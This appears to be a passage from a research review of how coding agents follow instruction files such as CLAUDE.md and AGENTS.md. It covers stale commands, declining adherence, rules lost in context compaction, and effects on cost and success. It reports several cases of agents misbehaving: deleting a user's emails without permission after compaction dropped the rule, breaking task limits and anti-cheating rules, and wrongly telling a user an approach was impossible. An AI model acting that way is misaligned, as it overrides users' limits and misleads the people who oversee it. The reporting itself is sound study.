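> New code must query the database only through `storage/`. This takes precedence over the patterns in existing code. The stock list, donations and deliveries pages still contain direct queries, which we are removing. Do not copy them, and do not convert them unless that is part of the task.

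There is good experimental evidence that agents follow an explicit rule in the instruction file even when the existing code does the opposite. Zhu and colleagues set all six existing endpoints in a small web service to one pattern, then wrote an instruction file that asked for the opposite pattern and said the rule took precedence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Sol used the requested pattern in 60 of 60 runs with the rule and in none of 60 without it. In four open-source repositories, adding a rule to the file raised the number of runs that used the new pattern and passed the tests from 0 to 117 of 120.

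A code sample isn't a reliable substitute for the rule. When the request contained only a sample of the new pattern, the agents used it and passed the tests in 38 of 60 runs. GPT-6 Sol succeeded in all 30 of its runs, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 8 of 30, perhaps because it treated the sample as one example among many, and the others contradicted it.

The last part of Larder's rule, to leave old pages alone, is a sensible precaution, but none of these studies tested it. They also did not test what happens when a project rule is meant to override existing code but a developer's personal file gives the code precedence. Anthropic warns that Claude may resolve such conflicts between instruction files arbitrarily. A developer who uses Xu and Wu's sentence could add an exception for rules that describe a migration. Once the migration is complete, the team should remove the list of old pages,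 or the rule will be out of date.

### Outdated commands and paths

An outdated convention affects the code the agent writes, but an outdated command or path may not, because the agent hits an error, finds another way and still delivers a correct fix. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) measured how much extra work these workarounds take.

They took three lines from the instruction files of active open-source projects, each of which had been correct until the code moved:

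- a command for running one group of tests in pyflow, a tool for analyzing Python programs;
- a procedure for adding a component to aghub, a project written in Rust;
- the location of a piece of code in cog, a tool for packaging machine-learning models.

Claude Code, running either Claude Haiku 5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5.5, had to fix 22 bugs in these projects. Across 732 trials, the researchers left the line outdated, corrected it or removed it, and kept everything else the same. They counted how often the agent used the old path.

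| Line | Left outdated | Removed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test command | 78 of 80 runs | 1 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Procedure | 55 of 80 runs | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Code location | 0 of 84 runs | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

Whether the outdated line mattered depended mostly on the task. Every fix to pyflow ended with running the tests, so the agent nearly always used the outdated command. In aghub, it used the old folder in 39 of 40 runs when the bug report was vague, but in only 16 of 40 when the report named the faulty function. None of the tasks in cog required the file whose listed location was wrong.

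The test command's failure was easy to miss. Its folder no longer existed, so the testing program found no tests and ended with an error. But the agent usually passed the output through `tail`, which shows only the last few lines. The system then reported that `tail` had succeeded, and Claude Code didn't flag the call as an error. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the outdated command, the agent's first check of its fix ran no tests.

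Agents still fixed the bug in 242 of 244 runs with the outdated lines and 240 of 244 with the corrected ones. On four of the pyflow tasks, Sonnet produced exactly the same change in all 15 runs, whichever version of the line it had. Scoring only the final code would therefore reveal no problem.

The outdated test command caused little measurable extra work. Sonnet needed about 7.8 tool calls per run with it, compared with 5.8 with the corrected command. This exploratory result did not remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and there was no clear difference for Haiku. But the two extra calls could recur in every session where the agent reaches the outdated line, and a single edit would correct that line.

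The agent's work is unlikely to lead anyone to correct the instruction file. The agent used an old path in 133 runs and found the right one in 130 of them, but mentioned the mismatch in its final reply in only 21. It never edited an instruction file or suggested correcting one. Leaving the file alone was defensible because the task asked only for a bug fix, but failing to mention the problem was harder to defend. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026) also found no cases of agents checking documentation against the code.

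Removing the test command left Sonnet's count at 7.8 calls, because the model had to work out how to run the tests itself. In aghub, agents sometimes guessed the old folder from the structure of the code even after the researchers had deleted every mention of it. Mohammadi and colleagues advise deleting an outdated standard, but they compare deletion only with leaving it in place. In both the test-command and aghub experiments, correcting the text worked better than deleting it or leaving it alone.

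## Does adherence weaken as a session goes on?

Agents often follow a rule less as they write more code in a session, but not on every task. In the largest experiment on this, adherence fell steeply on one task, fell more slowly on another and did not decline overall on a third. Once a session is long enough for compaction, rules can also disappear from the context window, especially rules given only in the chat. Repeating a rule close to when it applies helped in most of the experiments that measured this, but few of them used coding agents.

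### One trivial rule in 1,650 sessions

In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) gave Claude Code one rule, to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment `// @tracked`. According to the instruction file, an internal code-audit system needed the comment. After each of 1,650 sessions, a program checked the first line of every new or changed function, 16,050 functions in all.

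This rule tests adherence separately from ability. Any model that can write a function can write the comment, so an omission is unlikely to mean that the task was too hard or the rule unclear. The agent also had no reason to add the comment out of habit, and the existing code contained no examples to copy. In sessions without an instruction file, the comment appeared in none of 1,669 functions, so the agent was following the file whenever it added the comment.

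Most sessions used Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a small starter project for Next.js. The agent received one prompt and worked without further input. Across the main variations of the instruction file, it added the required comment to 60–68% of functions, so it broke a one-line rule about a third of the time. It left out at least one comment in 66% of sessions.

Even in the 112 of 1,150 sessions where the agent explicitly mentioned the rule, it left the comment out of 28% of functions. After accounting for the task, McMillan found no clear link between adding the comment and passing the project's tests, so there was no sign that the agent wrote better code when it left the comment out.

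### File length, position and contradictions

McMillan varied four features of the instruction files that developers often worry about.

| Feature | Versions | Functions with the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the file | 25, 100, 250 and 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Position of the rule in a 250-line file | Lines 2, 63, 128, 187 and 250 | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
| Number of files | CLAUDE.md alone; with AGENTS.md; with AGENTS.md and two subfolder files | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
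| Contradicting instruction in AGENTS.md | Absent, present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, which could mean that a feature has no effect or that the experiment was too small to find one. To distinguish these, McMillan calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the results fit "no effect" and "some effect". The results favored no effect by about 10 to 1 for file length and about 19 to 1 for the contradiction. The ratios depend on the effect size expected beforehand, but they stayed above 4 to 1 under every assumption McMillan tried.

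The other two features have no such support. Adherence was about 6 points lower with the rule on the last line than near the top, and about 6 points lower with four files than with one. The margin of error was also about 6 points in either direction, so the true differences could be anywhere from roughly zero to 12 points. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out effects larger than about 6 points, although McMillan concludes that it does. Putting an important rule near the top of the file is still a sensible precaution and takes no extra work.

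Between 25 and 500 lines, a longer file did not make the agent less likely to follow the tested rule, although Anthropic advises keeping each file under 200 lines. The experiment doesn't cover files of several thousand lines.

The result for contradictory instructions is harder to interpret. The first file required a comment inside function bodies, and the second said to keep ordinary comments out of them. Anthropic warns that the model may choose arbitrarily between conflicting instructions, yet adding the second one made no difference. The wording may explain this, since the first file said that functions "MUST" begin with an exact comment and the second gave general advice on readable code. McMillan didn't vary the wording, so two equally firm and specific rules might still interfere with each other.

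### Differences between tasks and models

The task mattered far more than the layout of the files.

| Task | Functions per session | Functions with the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Add an address that reports whether the service is running | 1.0 | 82.6% |
| Create a reusable button | 1.2 | 84.4% |
| Add user sign-in | 16.0 | 72.7% |
| Restructure an existing page layout around a sidebar | 17.5 | 45.1% |
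| Build an analytics dashboard | 15.0 | 71.3% |

The sidebar and dashboard tasks involved similar numbers of functions, but adherence differed by 26 points. This may be because the sidebar task was the only one that mainly changed existing code. Agents closely copy nearby code, and the code around an old function lacks the comment. But the two tasks differ in many other ways, and one task of each kind isn't enough to show that agents find the convention harder to follow when editing code than when writing it.

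Adherence also varied by model. With the same instruction file and tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 added the comment to 54.9% of functions, while the less capable Claude Sonnet 4.6 added it to 67.7%. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 82.0% in sessions where it wrote code, but in 18 of 100 sessions with an instruction file it asked a question instead. It also ran in a newer version of Claude Code that turned on extended reasoning by default, so the improvement may not come from the model alone.

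Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed a simple rule only 56.7% of the time on Umami, a larger web analytics project, so a team can't assume that its own agents will do so 60% to 68% of the time.

Newer models may well do better. Claude Opus 5, given a similar rule, had no omissions in most of Tsuchida and colleagues' sessions, while 34% of McMillan's main sessions had none. However, the tasks were different, and an agent has fewer chances to fail in a session with fewer functions.

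### The decline within a session

The largest effect McMillan reports is within sessions. On average, the odds that the agent included the comment fell by 5.6% with each additional function it wrote. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 5.6% drop in the odds is smaller than a drop of 5.6 percentage points in the chance.

Suppose an agent starts with an 80% chance of adding the comment, which is odds of 4 to 1. After 10 more functions, the odds are 4 × 0.944¹⁰, or about 2.25 to 1, which is a 69% chance. After 20 functions in total, they are about 1.26 to 1, which is a 56% chance.

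This calculation makes the decline look smoother and more predictable than it was. McMillan had not planned to measure the decline and noticed it only while analyzing the results, so a separate experiment is needed to confirm it. The average decline is unlikely to be due to chance, and it also appeared with Claude Opus 4.6 and on Umami. But McMillan did not test other harnesses or other companies' models.

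The three longer tasks also gave very different results. The last column below applies each task's own rate to the same imaginary 80% start.

| Task | Change in odds with each function | Chance after 10 more functions |
|---|---|---|
| User sign-in | No clear change | 81% |
| Sidebar | 4.5% lower | 72% |
| Dashboard | 16.9% lower | 39% |

Even within a task, the agent didn't gradually stop following the rule. In half of the sessions with an omission, the first one came by the fourth function. After the first omission, the agent still added the comment to 55% of functions. If it had simply lost track of the rule, it would have stopped almost completely.

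The kind of file the agent wrote also changed during a session. On the dashboard task, adherence in component files, which define reusable parts of a page, fell from 98% in the first three functions to 66% in functions 4 to 15 and 14% in functions 16 to 23. On the sidebar task, it fell from 66% to 35% and then 24%. Files that define whole pages and layouts had high adherence throughout, and the agent wrote more of them late in the session, so the overall rate seemed to recover near the end even though adherence in component files was still falling. On the sign-in task, adherence in component files fell from 90% to 55% and then rose to 84%.

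On some tasks, an agent follows even a trivial rule much less often in later functions, but no single rate of decline applies across tasks. The sessions were short, with a median of 14 turns (rounds in which the model replies and may use tools), so they can't show what happens over several hours of work.

Larder's team could therefore overestimate adherence if they check only the first few files of a large change. The agent might use the logger in its first three functions and `print` in a helper it writes near the end.

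### Distance and competing text

McMillan's experiment doesn't show why adherence fell. One possible cause is that as the context window fills, the rule gets further from the code the model is writing. Another is that newer text in the window influences what the model writes more than the rule does.

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tried to separate these causes in a scripted debugging session. In the second turn, the model read a file with eight formatting rules. Three required something in every reply, such as an incident number, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points. Between turns 5 and 25, the model had to write a long report on the incident, and a program checked it against the rules.

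Mistral Large 3 avoided bullet points in 73% of reports at turn 5 but only 33% at turn 16, though it always included the incident number. Two of the other three models with detailed results showed a similar gap between prohibitions and requirements. The fourth, Gemma 4 31B, followed nearly all the rules throughout.

To isolate the effect of length, Gamage added 20 descriptions of cloud-computing tools to the context in some runs and 20 neutral descriptions of similar length in others. The content of the tool descriptions, rather than their length, accounted for 62% to 100% of the extra failures in the two models tested this way, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. This suggests that competition weakens adherence more than distance does. Both models are old, however, and neither was among the four with detailed results for each rule.

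Gamage concludes that models' adherence to prohibitions weakens during a session, while their adherence to requirements persists. McMillan's results are a counterexample, since adherence to the `// @tracked` rule, which is a requirement, fell. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) also describes an experiment by Mittal with nearly the opposite result. Models doing a second task at the same time still respected prohibitions but often missed requirements that applied at the end of the reply.

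All three results could be explained by the model copying its own earlier output. When it puts an incident number in every reply, each reply becomes a new example of the rule, while avoiding bullet points leaves no such example. Similarly, after writing one function without `// @tracked`, the agent may leave the comment out of the next. None of these experiments tested this explanation, but it is consistent with how readily agents imitate the code around them.

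Experiments with chatbots have found similar declines as conversations get longer. Kutomanov describes SEQUOR, a 2026 benchmark in which models had to follow rules about style, language or format for 50 turns. Compliance fell by more than 11% between the first turn and the last with a single rule, and by more than 38% with several rules at once. When the user replaced a rule partway through, compliance returned to its starting level and then declined faster. Models evidently follow a rule more closely when it is recent. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), a chatbot that guides people through personal reflection kept to its length limit in 82% of replies early in a session and in 62% after the fifteenth turn.

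### The number of rules

Models also follow each rule less reliably when they have many to follow at once. The best-known early test is IFScale, which Jaroslawicz and colleagues published in 2025. A model had to write a business report using between 10 and 500 specified words, with each word counted as one instruction. At 500 instructions, even the best of 20 models followed 68%. According to *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), the strongest models held steady up to a certain number of instructions and then declined more sharply.

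Those models are now old, but newer ones still struggle when many rules apply to the same piece of text. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models on short writing tasks with 1 to 12 rules, such as the number of paragraphs or a letter to avoid, and used programs to check every reply. Once there were seven rules, GPT-5.5, the best model tested, met all of them in fewer than half of its replies. Twelve of the 15 models fell below half with three rules or fewer.

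With eight rules, the models met each one 41% of the time on average, but met all eight in only 5.7% of replies. Vasileva found that breaking one rule made little difference to the chance of breaking another, so the chance of meeting every rule falls quickly as rules are added. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, instead attribute an important part of the decline to tension between rules, which grows as developers add more. The two findings can be reconciled because Vasileva's test excluded the worst conflicts, which a real instruction file may contain. Vasileva's program discarded sets of rules that could not all be met, including about 98% of the candidate sets of 12.

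This may apply only partly to coding, because the rules in Vasileva's test all applied to the same short text, whereas a line of code in Larder might fall under one or two of the team's rules. Adherence probably depends on how many rules apply to a given piece of work, not how many the file contains. McMillan's results for file length are consistent with that, though they cover only one target rule.

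*TellOnce* (2026), which turns developers' corrections into rules for coding agents, offers more direct evidence. Agents followed 55.0% of the applicable preferences when their prompt contained all the rules and 54.0% when it contained only the relevant ones, so shortening the list didn't help. However, *Governance Decay* (2026) cites work by Dente, Satriani and Papotti in which agents violated structural requirements more often as the requirements for a piece of code accumulated.

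The number of rules can't by itself explain a decline like the one McMillan found, because the instruction file didn't change during the session. The number of rules could contribute when a developer keeps adding instructions in the chat.

### Rules lost in summaries

When compaction drops a rule from the summary, the model can follow it only by chance or because it already tends to behave that way. Claude Code restores the root instruction file after compaction, so the rules most at risk are those given in a prompt or in the chat. Most of the experiments below test rules of this kind.

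Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied this in OpenCode during runs of up to ten hours. In one set of tasks, an agent had to recreate an existing program, and the prompt gave three rules against cheating: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. At each compaction, the agent wrote a summary, following a prompt that asked it to include lasting constraints. A language model checked which of the three rules each summary contained, and its verdicts closely matched a researcher's on a sample of 110 summaries.

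| Model | Average number of rules missing | Summaries missing at least one | Summaries missing all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 of 3 | 99% | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 of 3 | 90% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 of 3 | 43% | 0% |

The average number of missing rules grew with repeated compaction, from 0.92 in the first summary to 1.93 in the tenth. Each summary builds on the previous one, so a rule that is dropped usually doesn't return. But part of the increase probably comes from the mix of models, because the GPT models compacted more often than Claude Opus 4.6 and so produced a larger share of the later summaries.

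A team might not notice any of this from the quality of the work. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about equally well on the tasks whether the harness compacted the context early and often or late and rarely. The agent can recover the goal and its progress by reading its own files, but it won't find a rule there that exists only in the conversation.

The experiment doesn't show that losing the rules caused cheating, because the agents that cheated had started before the first compaction. Salle and colleagues suggest that cheating could even cause the loss, since an agent that is already breaking a rule may be less likely to include that rule in a summary.

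They also examined 44 real sessions in which developers used Claude Code. From these they collected 269 constraints that the developers had stated before a compaction, and 81% of them were still in the next summary. The losses were very uneven:

| Kind of constraint | Missing from the summary |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
| What to leave alone | 36.8% |

Team conventions often concern how to work or what to leave alone, so they are more likely to be left out of a summary than these overall figures suggest. Suppose a developer asks an agent to add a supplier filter to Larder's stock page, and along the way types five instructions about things like when to commit and which tests to run first. If each instruction has an independent 36% chance of being left out, only about 11% of summaries would keep all five, though they would almost certainly keep the request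 for the filter.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found far heavier losses. Summaries kept only 17% of the constraints inserted into long conversations. In records of real coding agents, no summarizer kept more than 28.6% of 126 constraints from the original bug reports. Most of the summaries came from fairly small open-weight models, which is probably the main reason for the gap with Salle and colleagues' 81%. In the first test, the researchers also built many of the conversations by joining separate ones, so the inserted constraint often had little to do with the surrounding text. In both papers, however, instructions about how to work were among those most often lost.

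A rule's wording and timing affected whether it survived compaction, but neither came close to guaranteeing that it would. Introducing a rule with "This is an important constraint" raised the share of rules that one model kept from 24% to 38% with one summarization prompt, and from 9% to 22% with another. Rules that came shortly before the compaction were also more likely to be kept.

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues tested whether losing a rule during compaction changes what an agent does. They asked an agent to review an inbox and suggest emails to delete, but to do nothing until told. It obeyed in all 100 sessions before compaction, but afterward it deleted emails without permission in 30. The compaction summary had dropped the rule in 75 sessions, and the agent broke it in 28 of those (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 sessions (8%) where the summary had kept it.

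*The Missing Boundary* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison between summaries with and without the limits on what an agent may do. Agents broke the limits in 0% of runs when the summary kept them and in 87% when it left them out. The researchers tested areas where violations were already common, so 87% is not a typical rate. Still, the difference suggests that the violations come from leaving out the limits rather than from compaction itself.

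A summary can also lose the reason for a decision. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) describes a coding agent that had chosen an approach but had not built anything before its first compaction. Afterwards, it delivered a workaround instead and wrongly told the user that the original approach was impossible. This is a single case, but the same could happen to a convention that depends on an earlier discussion.

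The surest protection is to keep rules outside the summary. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message, save any lasting constraints to a separate list, and add the list back after compaction. The list captured 90% to 95% of the constraints. The share of test answers that followed the rule rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. Each question had two possible answers, so 54% was hardly better than guessing. Moving an important rule from the chat to the root instruction file should have a similar effect.

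### Reminders at the moment a rule applies

Even if a rule is reloaded after compaction, the agent may gradually stop following it again. Reloading also doesn't help in a session that never reaches compaction. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes a remedy used in OpenDev, an open-source coding agent. Bui regularly saw the problem in sessions with more than 15 tool calls. For example, an agent told to run the tests after every edit would do so at first, then stop after about 20 tool calls, although the instruction was still in its context window.

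After each step, OpenDev checks for eight situations in which agents often go wrong. These include declaring the work finished with items still on the to-do list, giving up after a failed tool call, and reading file after file without acting. If it finds one, it adds a short, specific reminder just before the model's next reply. The reminder is a user message because Bui found that models responded better to that than to another system message. OpenDev also limits how many times most reminders can appear, typically to between one and three. Without a limit, some appeared at every step and the agent got stuck responding to them.

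Bui says that the system works "measurably better" with reminders but gives no figures. The eight situations concern the agent's progress more than a team's conventions, so a reminder to use Larder's logger would be new.

Other experiments have measured the benefit of repetition, mostly outside coding:

- In the inbox experiment, repeating the rule in the first message after compaction reduced violations from 30 sessions to 13. It didn't eliminate them, perhaps because the summary had sometimes changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them.
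- In a 2024 benchmark that Kutomanov describes, models answered questions about images while the user gradually added rules. Repeating all the rules at the end of the input raised compliance by 22.3 points on average.
- In Mittal's experiment, repeating the instruction at the end of the prompt often brought compliance back to between 90% and 100%.

In the closest test for coding agents, Luo, Lai and colleagues (2026, *OPRD*) ran a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 200 programming tasks with and without reminders. The agent received a reminder only when the output of its last step suggested that it needed one, and each reminder applied only to the next action. With reminders, the agent made fewer errors of all four kinds that the researchers counted, including changes outside the scope of the task and failures to check its own edits. The paper's headline result, a fall from 446 errors to 222, comes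 from a model that the researchers retrained to behave as if it had received reminders, not from the reminders themselves.

*TellOnce* also checks the agent's work against the relevant rules as the agent acts, and intervenes when it finds a violation. This raised compliance from 55.0% to 70.1%. Since selecting the relevant rules had made no difference by itself, the improvement probably came from the timing and the checks.

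A team using Claude Code could set up its own reminders with hooks, which McMillan also recommends for rules that must hold throughout a session. Larder's hook might repeat the logger rule after the agent edits a Python file, and the changelog rule when the agent is about to finish. The changelog reminder is probably more useful, because agents often miss final steps like this. McMillan did not test hooks, so a team would have to compare sessions with and without them to find out how much they help.

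## Do instruction files make the work better or cheaper?

In the experiments so far, instruction files have made little difference to whether agents' code works. The results on cost are mixed. One team found that the files raised it by about a fifth, while another found that an agent finished sooner with an instruction file. Many teams want the files to produce code that reviewers accept, but these experiments mostly judged the code by running tests, which rarely detect that benefit.

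### Adherence, success and cost

An instruction file can change whether the agent follows a rule, whether its code works and how much the session costs, and these don't always change together. Suppose Larder's team adds the rule "Run the full test suite before you finish", and the suite takes ten minutes. The agent may follow the rule every time, but if the page of expiring stock would have worked anyway, the code is no better and the session takes ten minutes longer. The rule improves the code only when the suite catches a fault that the agent then fixes.

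Instructions can also change how well agents follow conventions without changing how often they complete the task. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, a written rule changed which pattern agents used in nearly every run, but 238 of the 240 runs passed the hidden tests, whatever guidance the agent had. The SWE-CC agents also followed more of a project's rules when the rules were in a local file, but fixed about the same number of bugs.

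A rule can also make the code worse. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), one agent applied a rule more broadly than the tasks called for. Its pass rate on hidden tests fell from 99.0% without the instruction file to 67.7% with it, while the pass rates of three other agents given the same file barely changed.

### Do agents complete more tasks?

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of this question and uses two sets of tasks. The first is SWE-bench Lite, 300 tasks from 11 popular Python projects. Those projects had no instruction files, so each agent generated one with its maker's recommended setup command. The researchers built the second set from 138 tasks in 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had already committed an instruction file. On these tasks, they compared the developers' file with a generated file and with no file.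 Each agent attempted each task once per condition.

The table shows the results for the second set.

| Agent and model | Success: no file | Success: generated file | Success: developers' file | Cost per task: no file | Cost per task: developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% | $1.15 | $1.30 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% | $0.38 | $0.54 |
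| Codex, GPT-5.1 Mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% | $0.18 | $0.19 |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% | $0.13 | $0.15 |

On average across the four agents, the developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 percentage points and the generated files lowered it by 1.8. On SWE-bench Lite, the generated files lowered it by about half a point. Each success rate in the table has a standard error of about 4 points, so average differences this small could easily be due to chance.

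Gloaguen and colleagues describe these results differently across versions of the paper. In the February abstract, they say that instruction files tend to reduce success, which is true only of the generated ones. In the abstract for ICLR, a machine learning conference, they report "no improvement", which fits the data better. In the February introduction, they give a 4% gain for developer-written files and a 3% loss for generated ones. These are probably relative changes, since 2.4 points is about 4% of the 59.6% average without a file.

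*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) also found no clear effect in 288 runs on 17 tasks from three Python projects. In each run, the agent had the project's full AGENTS.md in its prompt, a set of reference pages it could open, or neither. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 53.3% of runs with neither and 55.6% with AGENTS.md. Codex with GPT-5.5 passed 58.8% with neither and 56.9% with AGENTS.md.

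This experiment was too small to rule out a useful benefit. Khatri calculates that it would miss a true 30-point effect more than 40% of the time, and that reliably detecting a 10-point effect would take 120 to 200 tasks. Effects were hard to detect partly because agents either always passed or always failed most of the tasks, whatever text they were given. Khatri claims in the abstract that any effect is below 10 to 15 points, but concedes that the design can't firmly establish this.

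### Why the files don't help more

Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents didn't get to the right code meaningfully sooner with an instruction file, even though many of these files include an overview of the repository, which should help. Eight of the 12 developer-written files they used had one. The researchers counted the steps an agent took before it first opened or edited a file that the project's real fix had changed. One model, GPT-5.1 Mini, took longer with an instruction file, partly because it searched for the file and reread it even though the text was already in its context window.

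This is less surprising for a small project like Larder, where an agent can list the folders with one command and guess that `storage/` contains the storage layer. An overview probably helps more when a project has little other documentation. When the researchers deleted all other documentation from the 12 projects, generated instruction files raised success by 2.7% on average. Generated instruction files seem mostly to repeat what an agent can read elsewhere in the repository.

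Khatri examined the failures that came closest to passing and concluded that the agents lacked skill, not knowledge of the project. In one case, an agent built an entire compiler optimization but introduced a bug that an instruction file probably would not have prevented.

Another of Khatri's examples is less convincing. The task required the code to refresh a login token in advance, but the agent only retried after a request had failed. Khatri treats this as a poor design choice, but a team could easily write "refresh tokens before they expire" in its instructions, and an agent might then choose correctly. The project's actual AGENTS.md didn't help on this task. Claude Code passed two of three runs without it and one of three with it, which is too few runs to show that the file did harm.

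The content of the rules may also matter less than the people who write them expect. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) calls the evidence on written rules mixed and cites a study in which randomly chosen rules improved performance about as much as rules people had selected. In that study, only prohibitions helped on their own.

### Why cost went up

Gloaguen and colleagues found that generated files raised the cost of running the model by an average of 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on their own tasks. Developers' files raised it by an average of about 19%, and by 42% for GPT-5.2, based on the figures in the table above. The paper's text instead gives 19% as the largest increase. The increases in cost and number of steps were statistically significant for both kinds of file.

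The agents' recorded actions suggest that cost rose because agents followed the instructions. Agents used `uv`, a Python package manager, 1.6 times per task when the instruction file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. They used project-specific tools 2.5 times per task when the file mentioned them and fewer than 0.05 times otherwise. This gap may partly reflect that projects that rely on a tool are also the ones that mention it. But agents also used these tools more when the researchers added a file to the same tasks, so the files did change how agents worked.

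Agents also ran more tests and searched and read more files when they had an instruction file. With developer-written instruction files, GPT-5.2 produced about 20% more reasoning tokens (text in which the model works through a problem before acting), but GPT-5.1 Mini produced only 2% more. Gloaguen and colleagues infer that unnecessary requirements make tasks harder.

Instructions about testing accounted for much of the added cost. When the researchers removed the testing section from generated files, GPT-5.2's cost fell by 21% on their own tasks and 16% on SWE-bench Lite, with no significant change in success. File length had no clear relationship with cost or success, so shortening a file without removing requirements may save little.

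Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting these files to minimal requirements, such as which tools to use. That makes sense if the only goal is to pass the benchmark's tests at the lowest cost. But about half of the repositories in Zarzycki's data have a rule telling agents to check their work, and those teams presumably accept the cost of the extra test runs. The results support removing overviews and outdated steps more than they support removing rules the team wants agents to follow.

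### An experiment that found savings

Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) got a more favorable result in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*. They took 124 merged pull requests from 10 repositories, restored each project to its state before the change, and had Codex, running GPT-5.2-Codex, recreate the change with and without the project's AGENTS.md.

| Measure | Without AGENTS.md | With AGENTS.md | Change |
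|---|---|---|---|
| Median running time | 98.6 seconds | 70.3 seconds | −28.6% |
| Median output tokens | 2,925 | 2,440 | −16.6% |
| Median input tokens | 116,609 | 120,587 | +3.4% |

The reductions in time and output tokens were statistically significant, but the increase in input tokens was not. Input tokens are nearly all of the tokens in a session, so a drop in output tokens is weak evidence that the total fell.

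Lulla and colleagues don't give costs in dollars, but their average token counts allow a rough estimate. According to Khatri, Codex's count of input tokens includes cached input, which the model's provider has already processed and usually sells at a discount. On that basis, average uncached input fell by 6%, cached input by 10% and output by 20%, so the average cost must have fallen by between 6% and 20%, whatever the price of each kind of token. This fall is less certain than the fall in running time, because the differences in input tokens could be due to chance and a few very expensive runs strongly affect the averages.

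The researchers didn't test whether the code worked, so an agent that skipped a necessary check would still have counted as faster. They did look at 50 of the tasks and confirmed that the agent had made a real attempt, rather than producing an empty or aborted run.

### Can the two cost results be reconciled?

The company behind the agent can't explain why the two teams disagree. Khatri suggests that it does, because one team tested Codex and the other tested Claude, but Gloaguen and colleagues tested both. Their largest cost increase was for Codex with GPT-5.2, a close relative of the model that Lulla and colleagues used.

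The files' instructions about testing are a more promising explanation. In Khatri's experiment, the AGENTS.md of a compiler called opshin included a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.7 times per session without the warning and 2.4 times with it, and the average session became about 10 minutes shorter. The experiment covered only five tasks, so the difference could be chance, and Codex's running time didn't change. Still, it shows how a line about tests could shorten sessions, or lengthen them if it were something like "always run the full suite". Lulla and colleagues also kept only instruction files that covered conventions, architecture and a description of the project, so their files may have been more useful than average.

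The tasks differed too. Lulla and colleagues used only changes of at most 100 lines and five files, while those in Gloaguen and colleagues' own set averaged 119 lines and ran as high as 1,973. A larger change gives an agent more occasions to follow costly instructions. Lulla and colleagues speculate that agents saved time because the files described the project's structure, but that is hard to reconcile with the finding that agents didn't reach the relevant code any sooner.

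The papers use different measures, which explains some of the remaining disagreement. A session can finish sooner without using fewer tokens, for instance if the agent spends less time waiting for tests. But the results on output still conflict. With an instruction file, GPT-5.2 produced more reasoning tokens, which normally count as output, while GPT-5.2-Codex produced less output overall. Neither paper explains this difference. Running both models on the same tasks with the same files would show whether it comes from the models or from the tasks and files.

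### What the tests can't detect

Good functional tests accept any solution that works. Gloaguen and colleagues edited the tests for 25 of their 138 tasks because those tests required details that the task description hadn't specified, such as the exact wording of an error message. The edits make the benchmark fairer, but an agent gets no credit for matching a project's error wording unless the task description mentions it.

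The lack of a clear gain in success is therefore weak evidence about whether instruction files help with conventions. A better measure would be whether a project's maintainers would accept the code.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three Python projects to review 296 pull requests from agents, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an agent had written each one. They also reviewed 47 changes that people had written and the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. After adjusting for that acceptance rate, METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the agents' pull requests that pass the tests.

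Failing to follow the project's standards was one of the reasons for rejection. METR grouped it with bad style and verbose code under "code quality", so the results don't show how many rejections were due to conventions alone. It counted code that didn't solve the problem or broke something else separately. GPT-5 did substantially worse on code quality than Anthropic's models, and most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality.

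The agents were at a disadvantage because they had a single attempt and couldn't respond to feedback as a human contributor would, but the maintainers helped them by ignoring missing tests. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. METR thinks better prompts could fix many of the quality problems, but it didn't test whether instruction files would.

### Judging conventions separately from function

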